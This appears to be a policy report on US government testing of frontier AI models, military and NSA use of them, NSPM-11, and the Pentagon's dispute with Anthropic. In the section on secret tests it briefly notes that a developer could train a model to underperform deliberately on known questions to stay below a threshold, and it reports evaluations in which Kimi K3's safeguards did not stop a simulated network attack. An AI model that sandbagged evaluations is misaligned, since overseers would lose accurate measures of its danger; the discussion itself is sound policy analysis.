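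CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns held the job for days in April 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over that month and left in July. The evidence supports a removal only in Burns's case, though some accounts describe both departures that way. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall had resigned, and CyberScoop reported that the department gave no details of the circumstances. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also run the center since then.

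Past employment at a developer is a conflict of interest for someone who will judge that developer's models. But a strict rule against hiring developers' former staff would leave CAISI with few candidates. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, which makes it hard to tell whether it was protecting the center's independence or punishing a connection with the company.

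CAISI continued to report on Chinese models during the pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 17, rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. On July 23, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint study of a Moonshot AI model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and updated it on August 12.

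For the Kimi K3 study, the two institutes ran a public test built around 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

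The pause seems to be continuing for American models. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This is slightly too broad, given the two reports on Chinese models, but in early December the recent items on NIST's AI news page still didn't include an evaluation of an American model. Officials had tied the pause to putting the order into effect, and they finished the framework in August. Either they consider that work incomplete or the pause has continued after the stated reason for it ended.

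Other organizations have published some related results. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI, along with results for about 30 frontier models. UK AISI continues to report on American models, including OpenAI's two Astra models in December. Americans can now learn more from UK AISI than from CAISI about how dangerous American models are.

The White House's growing involvement with the center may make this worse. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but extra money wouldn't help the public much if the center still couldn't report its findings.

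In late June a House committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for an administration to close the center, but the center would have a guaranteed right to publish only if the law included one.

### How much should be secret?

The strongest practical argument for secret tests is that models can learn the answers. If a test's questions circulate widely, they can end up in the training data for later models, which then score well without being any better at the underlying task. A company could also train a model to do badly on known questions to keep it below a threshold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell of Scale, who argues that governments therefore need their own tests,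 with questions that no model has seen.

Findings can also help attackers. Criminals can learn which model to use from a report that a model can break into company networks and that its safeguards don't prevent this. If they know what a review covers, they can look for dangers it doesn't cover. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes this as the best argument for keeping the framework private, though the administration hadn't made that argument publicly.

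Both arguments are good reasons to keep test questions secret, and sometimes to delay a finding until a developer has fixed the problem. They are much weaker reasons to hide the framework. An attacker gains very little from knowing which agencies conduct a review, how long it lasts and what happens to a developer that fails. The case for publishing the exact threshold is weaker, because a company could aim to score just below it. But OpenAI describes its thresholds in words without revealing its test questions, and the government could do the same.

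Scale's chemistry benchmark shows how a tester can publish some material and withhold the rest. Its 600 questions cover topics that could be useful to either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale keeps the questions private but has published the main results. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly, and the average was about 50 percent. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Any developer can use that finding to improve its safeguards, and it reveals nothing about how to make a weapon.

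The government's own conduct also weakens the argument about attackers. CAISI and UK AISI publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed hacking, days before Moonshot AI was due to make the model downloadable by anyone. Publishing the warning was probably justified, because it gave defenders a little time to prepare and attackers would have found out soon anyway. But if such a report is safe to publish about a model that anyone can copy and modify, it's hard to see why every report on a closed American model must stay secret, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, monitor customers and close accounts.

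A commercial motive could explain the difference. Reports that Chinese models lag behind American ones help American companies, while reports on the dangers of American models may hurt them. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), a letter from senators about the pause, praised CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones "in a public fashion". There is no direct evidence that officials chose what to publish for this reason. Another possible reason is to protect American developers' confidential information, and CAISI needs their cooperation in a way that it doesn't need Moonshot AI's.

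Publication also lets outsiders check the testers' work. The Kimi K3 report states that the model's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark, and that the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Readers can discount the result if they think these conditions made it misleading. UK AISI's admission of a setup error in its test of the Astra models likewise helped readers judge its results. If the NSA made a similar mistake on its classified benchmark, only people with clearances could notice it, and that might exclude the model's developer.

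Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. The biggest companies saw a draft of the framework, which helps them plan their security, staffing and launch dates, but officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. In September, more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because they feared it would entrench the largest companies. They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive consumer group Public Citizen, which rarely agree about technology. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, has sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

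The harm to small companies may be limited for now, since Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many firms with less advanced systems. But without a definition of "state-of-the-art", a growing company can't tell when the framework will start to cover it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. That overstates officials' formal power under the order, but it is a fair warning about what can happen when they apply unwritten or unseen rules to companies that are afraid to refuse.

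Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with banking rules, which outside auditors need to understand to recognize a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules, since banks and the public can read the standards that examiners apply, but not the results, which bank examiners keep confidential.

### Senator Warner's bill

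Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants to make early testing compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it commercially. Developers would also have to supply the weights and any software needed to run the model, so the agency could test it on its own computers without the company watching.

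The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs very well, or that someone could modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The definition would cover biology as well as hacking, and would include open models, which the White House framework leaves out.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to judge which abilities are that dangerous. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, along with outside experts, some from AI companies. All would need top secret clearances. The board would keep minutes and give public notice of its meetings, but could close them to discuss classified or commercially sensitive information. The NSA would still do the testing, but this arrangement is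 more open than the executive order's, under which the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

A developer that released a model without submitting it to the NSA would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it failed to do so, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. The minimum comes to about $36 million a year, far more than California's maximum for a violation, though a company with billions in revenue could still afford it. Developers would also have to register their models with NIST before release.

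Even so, the bill doesn't create a license. The NSA would send the developer security guidance based on its tests, but following it would be voluntary. A developer that had handed over the model and waited 21 days could release it against the agency's advice. The drafting is muddled, however, because it calculates the fine by the number of days a model is available without the "voluntary" guidance. If the NSA were slow to send any, a company that had met the requirements might worry that it could still be fined.

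The bill would also set up a subsidized test site at the NSA, where companies, federal agencies and qualified independent experts could examine unreleased models. Operators of critical infrastructure could find out how a new model would affect their systems before its public release. Researchers could publish their work, with limits to protect classified information and companies' secrets. Whether outsiders learned anything would depend largely on how broad those limits were, as with the redactions in METR's work at Anthropic.

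Lori Trahan, one of the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, prefers to keep testing out of the intelligence agencies. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA has relevant expertise, since few organizations know more about breaking into computers. But for the same reason, an unreleased model that hacks unusually well would be valuable to it. The executive order calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but the clause in Warner's bill that gives the NSA a model's weights includes none.

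## How armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain and use the models

The NSA and the armed forces can buy models, so they don't need a testing program to get them. How they receive a model largely determines whether anyone at the developer can see what they do with it.

### Four ways to get a model

The simplest way for an agency to use a model is through a service that the developer runs on its own computers or a cloud provider's. The developer can usually run classifiers on the requests and answers, change the model or cut off a customer, although a government contract may limit which employees can read the content. DiMolfetta reported that federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through such a service in August 2026, a month after its public release.

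OpenAI intends to keep similar control on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates, and with engineers and safety researchers who hold clearances. OpenAI expects this to let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. OpenAI does not say there whether the cleared staff can read individual requests, or how many such staff there are. If one of them found misuse, classification could prevent them from describing it to colleagues without clearances, who probably make up most of the safety team.

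The second way is to install a copy of the model inside a government network, which may have no connection to the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility into it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a March filing that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology", as *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports.

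Anthropic made these statements to rebut a charge that it might sabotage military operations, so it had reason to stress how little control it had. But the Pentagon runs the networks and could have exposed a false claim, so the statements are probably accurate. In making them, Anthropic also in effect admitted that its safety team can't check whether classified users follow the usage policy. The remaining technical protection is the model's training, since a copy still tends to refuse whatever the developer trained it to refuse. An agency that downloads an open model can remove even this protection by retraining the model.

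Agencies also get models through resellers and contractors. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists several of their platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis firm Palantir builds and commanders use to find and track targets, and an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would supply Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, on Amazon's cloud. The developer's usage policy then has to be passed on through at least two contracts to reach the person typing the request. If a platform offers several models, the developer may not know whether its own contributed to a particular operation.

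The fourth way agencies get access to a model is to test it before release. The developer can record every request if it hosts the test, but not if the government holds the weights. Ordinary monitoring also does little to distinguish testing from misuse, because a tester measuring hacking ability will send the same requests as someone who wants to hack.

| Route | Who can see the requests | Who can change the model or switch it off | Can the developer's safety team monitor misuse? |
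|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the company | The agency, and the developer as far as contracts and clearances allow | Mainly the developer | Partly |
| Copy inside a government network | The agency | The agency, though the developer can supply new versions | Only if the agency shares its records |
| Reseller or contractor | The agency, and perhaps the contractor | Whoever runs the platform | Usually only through the contractor |
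| Test access | The testers, and the developer if it hosts the test | Whoever controls the computers | Only if it hosts the test |

### What the Pentagon has bought

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wanted the companies to develop AI agents for various missions. The companies may have received much less than the combined maximum of $800 million.

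Most military users access the models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but did not because of its dispute with Anthropic.

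GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, and much of the work is routine, such as planning, logistics and travel forms. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and that the data won't be used for training. These are sensible protections for military information, but they probably also give OpenAI less to examine if someone misuses the service.

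The classified agreements matter more for oversight. xAI reached one in February 2026 and OpenAI another a few days later. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that the companies will supply AI to its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry secret and more sensitive information, for "lawful operational use". Some of the companies develop models, while others mainly sell chips, cloud computing or databases, and the announcement doesn't explain which company will run whose model.

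Anthropic was not on the list, although the armed forces already relied on its model, Claude. In a statement about the dispute, Anthropic described Claude as "extensively deployed" at the Pentagon and other national security agencies for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The Pentagon has published none of the eight contracts. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress had been told only that the contracts allow all lawful use on classified systems. Warren (2026) asked for the full text, whether the terms were the same for every company, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly. She also objected that the Pentagon's evidence of success was a count of users. By May, 1.3 million people had tried GenAI.mil, but that number doesn't show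 whether the answers were right or whether anyone caught the errors.

### The limits in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI has published more about its classified agreement than the Pentagon has about any such agreement. The company lists three "red lines": its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that these limits are safer than Anthropic's original terms because OpenAI also controls the technical safeguards. But the contract language it quotes is weaker than the red lines in several places.

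The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" but forbids using it to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. According to Warren, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined "appropriate" precisely enough to settle a hard case, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

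OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen it. The quoted text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably read "Department policy" as whatever policy is in force at the time. The full contract may settle this, but OpenAI has released only excerpts.

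OpenAI's models run in the cloud, and the company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the "edge", meaning on the drone or missile itself. This is true of a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a cloud model could control a drone that has a working connection, or pick targets for a person to approve in seconds. In those cases, OpenAI's classifiers and staff with security clearances would be the main protection.

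OpenAI's surveillance terms improved after publication. The first version, announced on February 28, ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics of such wording worry that the Pentagon can buy commercial data on Americans that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. On March 2 OpenAI added a clause that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The clause closes that gap, but the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave another, because an agency that targets foreigners also collects messages from the Americans who talk to them. Warren has asked whether the eight agreements permit that kind of untargeted surveillance.

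If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. To do that it would first have to find out.

### What "any lawful use" changes

The developers that once banned military use have lifted or loosened their bans. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, but its license still forbade military use by most others.

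In June 2024 Anthropic began allowing selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking. By 2026 its customers were using Claude much more broadly, and the company was still refusing to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use whatever it bought for any lawful purpose.

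Suppose a Pentagon unit buys phone location records from a data broker and wants a model to work out who attended a series of protests. Under Anthropic's rule, this is mass domestic surveillance, and the company can object even if the Pentagon's lawyers have approved it. If the contract's only limit is that the use be lawful, the company must accept the lawyers' approval unless it can show that they misread the law. Under OpenAI's March clause, the project would break the contract whether or not it was legal. But if the unit runs a copy of the model inside a closed network, the companies are unlikely to learn of the project, and the three rules may have the same effect.

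The Pentagon has a serious argument for its rule. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and an officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wonder which supplier's policy covers the next request. This is a strong reason to keep companies out of individual operations, but a weaker reason to refuse limits agreed in advance, which the Pentagon accepted in its earlier contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon can also use another supplier if it dislikes the terms.

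The main problem with relying on the law is that legislators wrote much of it when surveillance took a lot of labor. Permitting searches through millions of records did little harm while no agency had enough analysts to carry them out. Models remove that limit, so lawful surveillance can grow enormously without Congress changing the law.

### The NSA and "all the models"

The NSA also hopes AI will greatly speed up work that now takes days or weeks. It collects more intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons systems than its analysts can get through. At a conference in September 2026, David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

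Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that this could cover both use and testing. Kosiba didn't say which models the agency uses or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. He promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law. A person can check a model's report that way, but would find it much harder to check the thousands of intercepted messages the model may have read to write it.

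OpenAI says that under its February agreement with the Pentagon, its services would not go to intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement. The public doesn't know whether the May agreement, or a separate one, has changed this.

The NSA's best-documented use of an AI model involves Anthropic's Mythos. The New York Times reported in August that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, under exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

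Protecting military networks is close to what Anthropic intended when it gave Mythos to selected defenders. Looking for weaknesses in a rival's networks is usually a first step toward breaking into them, though it can also help predict how that rival might attack. The reports describe experiments and don't establish whether the NSA has used Mythos in a real attack or whether Anthropic can see the agency's requests.

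DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. So at least some of the agency's access could be interrupted, unlike access to the classified copies of Claude that Anthropic described in court. The interruption came from a dispute with another part of the same government that wanted the agency to have the best models.

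### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order on testing, President Trump signed a memorandum on how national security agencies should buy and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and its attached guidance, which had forbidden uses such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

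**No outside control.** Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear from the grammar whether approval could permit any of these acts or only a modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses the more lenient reading, saying that companies can't disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval.

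Any army would want this assurance. Even if a supplier never meant to switch off a system during a battle, an enemy might hack the supplier and do it. A copy of the model inside a government network satisfies the clause easily. OpenAI's service is harder to fit, because the company claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, and a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system. The Pentagon could treat its signature on the contract as approval for OpenAI's classifiers. If it later withdrew that approval, OpenAI would have to choose between keeping its safeguards and keeping its customer. The clause therefore favors copies inside government networks, where a developer's safety team can see least.

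**Ending contracts.** Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors, so a developer that loses its own contract can't return as a subcontractor to a company such as Palantir. One refusal presumably isn't a pattern, but the memorandum doesn't define "pattern" or give the company a hearing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become requirements in government contracts, which would let an agency enforce them without proving a pattern.

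An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year when national security requires it, such as for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. The agency must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require it to tell Congress or the public, so outsiders might not learn which companies the government still uses after declaring them unacceptable.

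**Surveillance.** Section 2(d) of the memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism is fair on surveillance, because unlawful surveillance was already forbidden. The section does make commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, so Congress can question them about it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum more favorably, as part of a turn toward caution, and cites its testing requirements. Those requirements mostly concern whether a system works and stays under the government's control, and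 they add little protection for the people it might be used against.

**Autonomous weapons.** Section 3(a) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The directive's earlier version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires human judgment and sets rules meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' discretion.

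A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was also due within 90 days under Section 3(d). The public can read the rule against unlawful surveillance but not the annex, which could contain stricter limits, exceptions or neither.

### Since the deadline

The 90-day deadline for the new weapons directive passed on September 3, 2026. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not issued it by early December. It may be late, or officials may have finished it without publishing it, though the 2023 version was public. Until a new directive takes effect, the 2023 rules on human judgment and testing should still apply.

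On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a November 30 memo called for the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027, and for its commander to be nominated by January 7. A new command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

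Vincent's report does not connect the command to NSPM-11 or to a particular developer's model, and many military drones use small, specialized programs instead of a chatbot's underlying model. But the command has a start date and will be a large customer for autonomous systems, while the policy on how much human judgment to require is still under revision.

### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy on military AI in June 2022. It permits AI in weapons but opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires military AI projects to assess ethical risks and make named people responsible for them. These rules bind the ministry whatever a supplier's usage policy permits.

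British forces depend heavily on American suppliers. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to provide secure cloud services to the Ministry of Defence. Such systems can keep British data under British control, but Britain might still not get a new American model if the US government restricted its export, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. NSPM-11 protects only American agencies from being cut off.

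In Britain, too, testing and military use are less separate than the institutions' names suggest. When the government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Defense scientists have good reason to study how people could misuse a model, and the same findings could help them decide what to buy.

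### China

The Chinese armed forces can use open models without the developer's permission. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta called the use unauthorized but couldn't stop it, because the researchers had their own copy of the model. The researchers' papers didn't establish how well the tool worked or whether any unit had adopted it.

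China now has strong open models of its own. In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese military procurement notices and patents that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, which said the vehicle used DeepSeek's model to drive itself. Tenders and company brochures are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has working. These show that China's military wants many of the same things as the Pentagon, including faster analysis and drones that need less supervision.

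A Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse military or intelligence use of its models. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese developer has had a public dispute with the army like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. DeepSeek's staff also cannot see military users who run an open model on their own computers, just as Meta's staff could not see ChatBIT's makers. American officials often cite Chinese competition as a reason to adopt models quickly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thinks Beijing may be closer to a model like Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope".

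## How governments can put pressure on developers

In 2026 the US government canceled Anthropic's military contracts, declared the company a supply-chain risk, threatened to compel its services and restricted who could use its newest models. Anthropic sued over the ban on its products, and two federal courts have reached opposite results.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

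Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Amodei argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

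On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On February 24, he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usage restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

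Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

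A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier could endanger national security, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth made the formal finding against Anthropic on March 3, four days after announcing it, and relied mainly on a four-page memo by Michael. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

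### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A 2010 law, section 3252 of title 10, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Companies can challenge such a decision in an ordinary federal trial court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers more risks, including that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that law has 60 days to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

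On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes Lin as calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, and Lin (2026) said it didn't force the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

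On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges thought that interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a conflict was worse than a financial loss to one company. The ruling concerned interim harm, so it didn't settle whether the designation was lawful.

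Lin gave a final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, and it had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. They argued instead that the government could no longer trust the company.

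Lin thought the government's own words showed why it had lost that trust. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" business dispute into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them. She also found that the 2010 law didn't cover Anthropic, that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also overturned decisions by eight civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

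In early September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law, though the statement sounded like defiance of the court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, and that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't access an installed model, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech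 but thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It also held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic later argued its case to Hegseth and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read the word as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a company openly enforcing its contract.

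| Government measure | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | The president's directive | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Hegseth's directive | Struck down by Lin |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's national security systems | 2010 law | Struck down by Lin |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 law | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, rehearing requested |

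The different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's account is more convincing. The refusal started the dispute, but Michael wrote in his memo that the publicity was one of the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law is also more convincing than the majority's. Every developer shapes its models through training, so under the majority's reading an official could exclude almost any developer after a disagreement over terms.

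Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Another appeals court has put the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold at both sides' request.

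### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that the armed forces should be under democratic control. If a supplier can forbid something that Congress permits, its unelected executives are setting a limit on national defense. The limit would matter most in an emergency, when the Pentagon would have little time to find another supplier.

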